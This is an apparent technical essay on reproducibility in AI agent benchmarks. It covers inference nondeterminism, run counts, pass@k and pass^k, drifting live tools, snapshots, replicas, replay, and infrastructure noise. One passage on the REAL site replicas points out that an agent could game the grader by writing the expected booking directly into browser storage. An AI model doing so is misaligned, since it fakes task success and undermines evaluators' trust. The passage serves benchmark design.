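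The order changes because servers process requests from many users in batches, and kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide their work differently for batches of different sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processor cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four such requests, each core has complete sums to work on, so it adds from left to right and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

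A server is therefore deterministic if its input includes all the requests it receives. But a single user controls only one of those requests, and the others are hidden state for that user.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

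Such differences can largely cancel out in an average score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The text of the solution changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Each model's accuracy moved by about 0.3 percentage points. Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because each reply determines what they see next.

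### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might split the calculations for a 1,000-token text into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. The batch-invariant version always cuts after every 256 tokens, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

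The fixed order makes the model slower because a kernel can no longer divide the work in the way that is fastest for each batch. In the first test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. SGLang's developers then added the method to their program. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

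Later measurements under heavier load were less favourable. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels could cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. To avoid this slowdown, they kept the fast kernels and padded every batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant during generation. Xin and colleagues fixed only the few choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program.

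As of late 2026, both programs leave these modes off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token, before the software picks one. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced some mismatches. With one common setting, scores matched in only 193 of vLLM's 296 comparisons between different batches.

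Qin and colleagues also varied how much text from earlier requests the server had kept in memory. This affects agents in particular, because they resend the growing conversation at every step, and the server may have to recompute parts it has discarded. With its standard settings, vLLM gave matching results in only 3 of 14 such comparisons on Llama.

Even a mode that works perfectly guarantees identical output only on the same setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how the model is split across GPUs. A second laboratory that runs the same model on different GPUs may therefore get different answers.

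### What users of hosted models can't control

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers can't choose the kernels, the hardware or the other requests in the batch. They also can't stop any of these from changing between two evaluations.

OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" at repeatable output when a request includes a seed. Each response carries a fingerprint of the server's configuration, so users can detect when it changes. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* notes that answers can vary even if the seed and the fingerprint both match, and that longer answers vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that one of the company's interfaces marks it as deprecated and another doesn't offer it.

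Temperature 0 isn't a dependable alternative. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the temperature setting, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0. Some recent models don't let users change the temperature. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many companies' models. OpenAI likewise rejects requests that set a temperature for GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra*. For models like these, an evaluator can only run the agent several times and measure how much its results vary.

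### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two agent harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers use or recommend. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

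| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation behind the 2.2- to 6.0-point spread mentioned earlier. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairs and rose in the other four, and at temperature 0 it was above 1.5 points for three of the six agents. The increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

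Lowering the temperature delayed the point at which two runs on the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in a run that may contain thousands of tokens.

One pair of runs at temperature 0 shows how a small difference can grow. Qwen3-32B had to change a class in Django, a library for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. The runs diverged before either had used a tool, so the environment can't have caused the first difference.

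The table also shows that using temperature 0 to make an agent more repeatable can lower its score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of random exploration, though they didn't test this explanation. A benchmark that required temperature 0 would put some models at a disadvantage by measuring a much weaker agent than the one people use.

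Seeded sampling avoids this problem. SGLang's deterministic mode can run a model at its normal temperature and still repeat its output, because it uses a hash function to compute the random part of each choice from a seed. This doesn't change the probabilities, so the agent stays the same. But Xin and colleagues found that, in this mode, a seeded answer changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used certain different sampling settings.

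Repeated runs can also agree only because they share a seed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the user supplies another. If the environment is also deterministic, ten runs with the default seed are identical, and their standard deviation of zero is no evidence of how the agent usually performs. An evaluator who wants ten independent runs has to supply ten different seeds.

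### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. The variances of independent results add, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time. With ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 2.1 / √10, or about 0.67 points, and a gap of at least 2 points appears by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

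The same reasoning gives the number of runs to plan for. If σ is the standard deviation of one run and Δ is the true gap between the agents, each agent needs about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed:

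| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. To use the formula, the evaluator must already know σ, which they can't estimate from a single run, so the smallest numbers in the table are useful only if someone has already measured the variation.

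These figures apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 equally unpredictable tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gap would take almost 90 runs per agent, though the total number of attempts would be about the same.

Comparisons of methods that automatically improve agents can need even more runs, because each run produces a different agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the improvements reported in nine papers on such methods. The median was 3.4 points and the lower quartile was 1.2. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, detecting a 3.4-point gap would take 23 independent runs per method, and detecting a 1.2-point gap would take 181. On SpreadsheetBench, the same gaps would take 5 and 33 runs.

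A few runs may be enough to rank agents whose scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

### Noise over runs and uncertainty over tasks

Running an agent more times on a particular list of tasks gives a better estimate of how well it does on that list. It doesn't show whether the agent would do equally well on other tasks of the same kind, because the list is only a sample of them.

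An agent's average score of 50% can be uncertain for different reasons. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, it gets the same score in every run, but its score could differ on another list of tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, its score varies from run to run, but the choice of tasks doesn't matter.

Real agents are somewhere in between. If the N tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one R times, the variance of its average score is

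(B + W / R) / N.

B is the variance of pᵢ between tasks, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single attempt. More runs reduce only the term that contains W.

For example, suppose an agent solves half of 500 tasks and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run estimates its success rate on all tasks of this kind with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce this only to about 1.7 points, and reducing it further requires more tasks.

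In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) measured how much of the uncertainty in a model's score comes from the runs and how much from the tasks. The study ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 12 were too close to separate. Zhou still recommends two or three runs, because an evaluator can't distinguish the two sources of uncertainty without repetition. These models weren't agents, so the balance may differ in longer tasks.

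Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than these figures suggest, because a task that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other, so part of the uncertainty about the tasks cancels out. Using the same seed for both agents cancels part of the uncertainty from random numbers in the same way.

The noise between runs often comes from a limited group of tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passing came from the other 16. Repeating those 16 reveals more than repeating the ones the model always passes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) concentrated its repeats on one task, running each combination of a coding agent and a model 52 times. This shows the variation on that task in detail but gives no evidence about other tasks.

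Using a language model as the grader adds noise to the scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured this noise by having the grader judge the same recorded trajectories three times. The score had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 points for Kimi 2.6. Repeating the whole evaluation, with a fresh agent, environment and simulated user, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively. These are rough estimates from three repetitions, and the agents' settings may have differed between the two tests, but the results suggest that the grader can account for much of the variation.

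### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average over runs doesn't show whether an agent is reliable, but pass@k and pass^k do. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

An evaluator who has made m attempts at each task can estimate both for any k up to m. If c of the m attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

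pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. The first formula subtracts the share of selections that contain only failures, and the second counts the share that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent solved a task in 6 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of those attempts. Four contain only failures, so pass@3 is about 97%, and 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 17%. Cubing the observed success rate would instead give 0.6³, or about 22%, for pass^3. That method overestimates pass^k on average, whereas the formula is unbiased.

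The average success rate doesn't determine pass@k or pass^k. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its normal temperature, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, averaging 63.5% with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Consistency depends on more than the model, however, because Devstral-2 also had the study's largest gain from extra attempts, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, when it ran with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

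pass@k is useful if someone can recognise a successful attempt, for example by running a program's tests, and discard the others. pass^k is more relevant if every attempt has consequences. In the unseeded refund shop, agent A, which never retries, handles five customers in a row correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 82% for agent B, which retries once.

Both measures also depend on what the harness keeps the same across attempts. If all five attempts at a task use the same environment seed, agent A gets the same result each time. Over many tasks with different seeds, its pass@5 and pass^5 are then both 80%. This makes A look perfectly consistent, although in the real shop it would fail one customer in five at random.

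### Consistent agents are not necessarily accurate

A regulator may ask a bank to reproduce an old decision. Khatchadourian argues that pass^k is the right standard for this, because an examiner who picks several past decisions expects the bank to reproduce all of them. An attempt succeeds if it repeats the recorded decision, even if that decision was wrong.

Khatchadourian's Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness measures an agent's consistency across runs separately from its accuracy. It checks whether repeated runs call the same tools in the same order, with the same arguments, and reach the same final decision. It also checks whether the agent's stated reasons match the evidence it retrieved. The study compared words and numbers by fixed rules, rather than with a language model, to avoid adding another source of randomness.

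Khatchadourian tested seven models at temperature 0 on three sets of 50 cases, covering suspicious transactions, investment limits and faulty data. Across more than 4,700 runs, small models with 7 to 20 billion parameters almost always repeated their decisions, but only 20% to 42% of those decisions were correct. Larger models such as Claude and Gemini repeated their decisions in 50% to 96% of cases, and their accuracy varied. No model combined perfect repetition with high accuracy.

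Overall, the correlation between repeating a decision and getting it right was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.49 to 0.31, so consistent models could still be noticeably less accurate or somewhat more accurate than others. The 21 data points also come from only seven models, each tested on three sets of cases, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent points would.

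## External tools whose content changes

Repeated runs measure an agent's own randomness only if the environment stays the same between them. The evaluator can't ensure this when a benchmark sends agents to a live website, search engine or payment service, because other people run these services and change them without notice.

### A transition rule that depends on the date

The state of a live service is on someone else's servers, where the harness can't save it, restore it or see most of it. A Markov decision process could include the whole internet and the people who edit it, but no laboratory could reset it. If the state includes only what the harness can observe, the transition probabilities depend on the date τ, and P(s′ | s, a) becomes P_τ(s′ | s, a). An agent evaluated in March and again in June is then tested in two different processes.

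Suppose the refund shop uses an outside payment service that rejects 20% of refund calls in March and 50% in June. Agent A, which calls once, has a value of 0.80 in March and 0.50 in June. Agent B, which retries once, has values of 0.96 and 0.75. A laboratory that tests A in March and B in June will rank A first, although B is better on both dates. More runs make the laboratory more confident in the wrong ranking, because each agent's average approaches its value on the date of the test.

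### How much live tools change

Many recent benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs called MCP servers to offer tools to language models. MCP standardizes the format of calls, but the tools and their data can still change. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) presented MCP as a stable interface that would overcome the instability of earlier web tools. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the tools and data change.

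*MCPEvol-Bench* monitored remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The study also found that the latest versions of 515 servers had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in what tools return by repeating recorded calls on the live servers and comparing the results, without using a language model. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the recorded result and 67% returned something different without an error. Only 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data. The table shows six of the categories and the total.

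| Kind of server | Completed calls | Same result as before |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| All servers | 938 | 33% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the legal servers, which received 46% of the calls. It also doesn't measure how many tasks would now have a different outcome, since an agent may not need the part of a result that changed.

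Kamiński and colleagues left out 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons, and sampled only servers that had worked when they made the recordings. This may explain the gap between their 0.4% and the fall in availability that *MCPEvol-Bench* found. If all 320 calls were permanent failures, the share of broken calls would be 26%.

Silent changes to a tool's content are a bigger problem for a benchmark than tool failures. An evaluator can find an error message in the log, but an agent that correctly reports a changed fact looks the same as one that made a mistake.

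### The same agents on live and stored pages

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that can run the same agent on either the live web or a stored snapshot. One question from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, asked who was the richest billionaire in April 2025 from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent gave the expected answer, Zhang Yiming, when it used the snapshot.

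On the live web, the search engine returned an outdated ranking and the agent answered Zhong Shanshan. In another version of the test, the search results contained no text, so the agent had to open the pages, but the Forbes site blocked its requests. When it reached the 20-step limit, the agent named Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate it had found in an article it could open.

Zhu and colleagues also compared live and stored pages on all of BFCL's web search tasks and all of MultiAgentBench's research tasks. The table shows the average scores in percent.

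| Test set | Model | Live web | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

All four scores were higher on the snapshot, by 7 to 38 points. Zhu and colleagues warn that these gaps don't measure the effect of a changing web, because the snapshot also gave the agents different material. For the BFCL tasks, they collected the pages the benchmark lists as sources, added other search results and some irrelevant text, and had a language model summarise the pages.

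The summaries could make a task much easier. In the tea example, the stored Forbes record had 176 characters, while a page from the live web had about 13,000 and began with menus. The record contained the news that Zhang had moved up to second place on a wealth ranking but didn't state that he was the richest, so the agent may have given the expected answer partly because the snapshot contained few other names.

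The environment also changed the gaps between the models' scores. Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points on the live web to 19.5 on the snapshot, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35. A score on stored pages therefore measures performance on a different task, rather than the same performance with less noise.

### Replicas of websites

One remedy is to build a copy of the website. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, with 112 tasks to do on them. The prices, messages, dates and time zones are fixed. Each replica is a working program, so it can respond to actions that nobody has recorded. People given three minutes per task solved 96% of the tasks, which is good evidence that the replicas work well enough to make the tasks possible.

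The sites keep bookings, messages and similar data in the browser's local storage. The harness compares this storage before and after the run to check whether the agent made the required changes. Visiting `/clear` restores the default data. If the task asks for information, a language model grades the agent's answer, so the grade can vary even though the site stays the same.

Garg and colleagues describe REAL as a POMDP with deterministic transitions and define its state as the complete state of the browser, but `/clear` resets only the local storage. If a harness keeps the same browser open between tasks, open tabs or data in a page's memory could carry over, so every run should also start in a fresh browser.

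Keeping the graded data in the browser also means an agent could change it without using the site. REAL lets agents use low-level browser commands, including running their own code in the page, so an agent could write the expected booking straight into the storage.

The replicas also leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, so they can't test whether an agent would get past these on the real sites. The developers host the replicas, which saves other laboratories work, but an update to the code could change everyone's environment. Each score should therefore be reported with the version of the replica used.

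### Frozen document collections

Nobody can copy the whole web, but a benchmark of research questions may need only a small part of it. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions, lets agents search the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions with their answers and asked it to find web pages that supported each step. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for those simpler questions.

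Only 830 questions, about two thirds of the original set, were kept after this process. The rest were removed because o3 found no evidence, a page couldn't be downloaded, or the students couldn't confirm the answer. The questions that were kept are probably easier on average, because their evidence was easier to find.

The search tool can vary even when the documents stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested each model with BM25, which matches words, and with an embedding model, which finds texts with similar meanings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

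| Model | BM25 | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Two laboratories can both report a BrowseComp-Plus score but have tested their agents in different environments, because their search tools can differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4 when both used BM25 but lost when both used embedding search. The standard tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) let agents explore the same documents with command-line tools and no search index.

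A small collection may also exaggerate the benefit of a good search tool. Chen and colleagues added web pages until they had almost 9.8 million documents, then retested two weaker models. Embedding search still beat BM25, and they concluded that the original collection was large enough. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage of embedding search shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7.

### Cached responses with a simulated fallback

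Documents are relatively easy to freeze because the agent only reads them. Interactive tools may accept millions of different requests, too many to store a response to each. ToolBench, an early benchmark of thousands of online tools, had this problem. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried its tools again in *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

When an agent calls a tool, StableToolBench first looks for a saved response to the same request. If there is none, it calls the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a simulated response from the tool's documentation and up to five saved examples. The system saves each new response, real or simulated, for later runs.

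The saved responses are therefore part of the environment's state, and they change as people use the benchmark. If two laboratories start with the same collection and then test different agents, they end up with different environments. A third agent could get a real response in one laboratory and an invented one in the other. To repeat an evaluation, a laboratory must start every run with the exact collection that existed when the original evaluation began.

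Because StableToolBench saves only one response per request, agent B's retry would also get the same error as its first refund call.

The successor system, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), replaces the live services with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 95,000 requests and responses from more than 7,000 tools. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning to the real response, the model's responses scored 89 to 94 for tools it had seen in training, but only 70 for successful calls to new tools.

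A simulated response can score high on similarity to the real one and still contain factual errors. For example, a simulated weather report may closely resemble the real one but give the wrong temperature, and an agent that relies on it will give a wrong answer. The simulated tools may also respond differently to the same call, even at a sampling temperature of 0, which Guo and colleagues used.

### Recorded worlds

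DynamicMCPBench uses a form of response replay with no invented responses. It lets an agent solve a task on live servers, records every call and result, and then tests other agents against the recording.

A language model reads the descriptions of a server's tools and writes a realistic request. In one example, a user wants to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google using their latest share data, quarterly earnings and one year of prices. An agent called the explorer then carries out the request on the live servers. If it succeeds, another model turns the recording of the run into a list of checkpoints.

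Most checkpoints require the agent to call a suitable tool, sometimes with particular arguments. In the example, the agent must request one year of prices using either `download` or `get_price_history`. Other checkpoints require a certain value to appear in a result. A task can also forbid actions, such as deleting data, or require some steps to come before others.

Kamiński and colleagues call this scoring by effects. They chose it because a fixed answer to a question about today's share price is soon out of date. Human reviewers found 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. The grade still depends partly on the agent's wording. In the share example, one checkpoint requires terms such as "balance sheet" in the final message.

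The main study tested 24 models on 750 tasks drawn from 121 servers. A task counted as solved only if the model solved it in all three attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and the weakest solved 7.2%. 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools to 13% on those that needed five or more.

#### What happens when an agent takes another route

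During a test, the harness compares each call with the recorded ones. If the arguments are at least 75% similar to those of a recorded call, the agent receives that call's result. Otherwise it gets an error. Agents can make the recorded calls in a different order, but they can't use an approach that the explorer never tried, even if it would have worked on the live server. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation so that every model faces the same environment.

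In the share example, the grader accepts `get_price_history`, but the explorer used only `download`. Under the replay rule, an agent that chose `get_price_history` would get an error and fail a task that the tool could have solved. For 84.5% of the checkpoints that require a tool, the grader lists no alternative.

The 75% rule can also cause the opposite mistake. The dates 2024-03-01 and 2025-03-01 differ in only one of ten characters, so an agent that requested the wrong year could receive data for the right one. The grader would detect the error only if a checkpoint tested the date.

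A human check of one model's results suggests that unfair failures are much more common than undeserved passes. Across 975 judgments, annotators agreed with 95% of the passes but would have passed half of the runs that the grader failed. The missing routes are only one cause of unfair failures, since the checkpoints can also be too strict. The scores are therefore better read as lower bounds.

It is less clear whether the ranking is fair. An agent that works like the explorer will find more of its calls in the recording. Several companies' models helped create the tasks, and GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of those from its own model family but only 46.4% of the others. MiniMax-M3 did worse on its own family's tasks, solving 24.0% of them and 43.0% of the others. When Kamiński and colleagues scored each model without the tasks from its own family, the ranking hardly changed, although GLM-5.1 dropped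 from second to third. This suggests that favouritism between related models has little effect on the ranking, but the annotators checked only one model, so the strict replay could still penalise some models more than others.

Replay also preserves mistakes in the tasks. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the explorer's recording doesn't satisfy every checkpoint. Removing these tasks raised each model's score by about six points and didn't change the models' ranking.

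### Testing whether agents cope with change

The remedies so far are meant to keep changes out of the benchmark. *MCPEvol-Bench* instead tests whether agents can handle them. It has 201 tasks for 123 MCP servers, and each server comes in three versions. Every agent attempts the same tasks with all three.

Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the researchers had a language model write new versions. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewriting a description, and edited the server's code. A second model tested the result. The middle version went through three rounds and the late version five. Another language model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10.

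| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |

A test on the original servers alone would have shown almost no difference between these three models, but Opus led by half a point or more on the late versions. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while agents chose the wrong tool or formatted a call incorrectly about as often as before.

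Even a new tool description can change what an agent does. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The agent originally searched by city and got a perfect score. The search tool's new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched only for trains between two stations, and scored 5.

These results may arise partly because the researchers wrote and checked the tasks on the original servers, so any change could make the tasks harder. A second experiment with 50 real older versions supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, whereas in the main experiment it did worse on the newer servers. Both results would follow if agents do best on the version for which the tasks were written. *MCPEvol-Bench* instead treats the second result as confirmation that real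 changes cause the same problems.

The benchmark fixes the code of each version in a package that other laboratories can install. They can therefore reproduce the interface changes, but not necessarily the data. If the train tool queries a live timetable, a search for "next Wednesday" will return different trains each week.

### Live runs with dates and checks

Evaluators who want to know how an agent copes with today's web, including outdated search results and pages that refuse its requests, have to test it live. Their score then describes the agent during the period of the test. Kamiński and colleagues include a live mode in DynamicMCPBench but don't use it for their ranking, because a model's score would depend on the date of the run.

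Comparing agents is easier if they run during the same period, preferably taking turns on each task. In the example at the start of this section, B would then lead A by 16 points in March and 25 in June, so even a fair comparison may not give the same gap later.

An evaluator can detect such changes by regularly running a fixed script that performs the correct actions. If the script's success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the payment service has changed. A language-model agent is less suitable for this check because the company hosting the model may have changed the model too.

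DynamicMCPBench's refresh step, which produced the drift measurements above, similarly repeats the recorded calls on the live servers and flags tasks whose effects no longer occur. However, removing every task with a changed result would distort the benchmark, because most of the developer tasks would stay and most of the science tasks would go. It makes more sense to remove a task only if the script can no longer complete it, and to report which tasks were removed.

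Saving the responses from a live run lets others find out why an agent failed, though it doesn't make the run repeatable. Zhu and colleagues could trace an agent naming the wrong billionaire to an outdated search result because they had kept the full trajectory.

Researchers can also combine live and frozen tests. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents – Until It Doesn't* (2026) evaluates search agents on the frozen documents of BrowseComp-Plus and on benchmarks that use the live web. If a change to an agent improves scores only on the frozen documents, the improvement may depend on that collection or its search tool. If scores improve only on the live web, researchers should repeat the live comparison before crediting the change, because the web may have changed between runs.

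## Clock time, machine load and events that do not wait

An environment can also change during a single run, while the agent is thinking. In an ordinary MDP, nothing happens between two actions, so an agent that takes a minute to decide faces the same situation as one that takes a second. With real services, timing matters because a login can expire, a server can refuse the tenth call in a minute, or another customer can buy the last seat on a train.

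### Steps that take time

A semi-Markov decision process adds durations to the model by replacing P(s′ | s, a) with P(s′, t | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ after t seconds. These probabilities still depend only on the present state and action. The process is called "semi-Markov" because, partway through a step, the future can also depend on how long the step has lasted.

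Suppose the refund shop can't refund an order once the warehouse has shipped it, and the warehouse ships each waiting order with a probability of 1% per second. The refund call takes no time and still fails 20% of the time. If a model thinks for d seconds before each call, the first call succeeds with probability

P(refunded | paid, refund) = 0.8 × 0.99ᵈ.

The table shows the values of agent A, which calls once, and agent B, which retries once.

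| Thinking time before each call | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 60 seconds | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The transition rule in the same shop therefore depends on the model's speed. B's policy does better than A's when both run at the same speed, but worse when B's model is slow and A's is fast.

An evaluator can restore a single rule by making the delay part of the action, as in "wait 60 seconds, then call refund". But the agent doesn't fully control this delay, which also depends on how busy the model's server is. The same model could therefore face a different rule at night than at noon.

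Fixing the seed doesn't fix how long the model takes to act. If the seed makes the warehouse ship an order at second 40, a refund call at second 38 can succeed, but one at second 41 can't. A model whose thinking time varies by a few seconds may pass one run and fail the next. To repeat a run exactly, the harness needs the time of every action as well as the sequence.

### How much memory the machine has

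The machine that runs a task can affect the score even if the task has no deadline. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Epoch AI, each task in this benchmark has an instruction, a container and a test script. Agents may install software, compile programs and run tests, all of which take memory and processor time.

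Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Container software has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The service behind the leaderboard followed the same specification but tolerated such spikes.

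Anthropic then compared six settings, from this strict limit (1×) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

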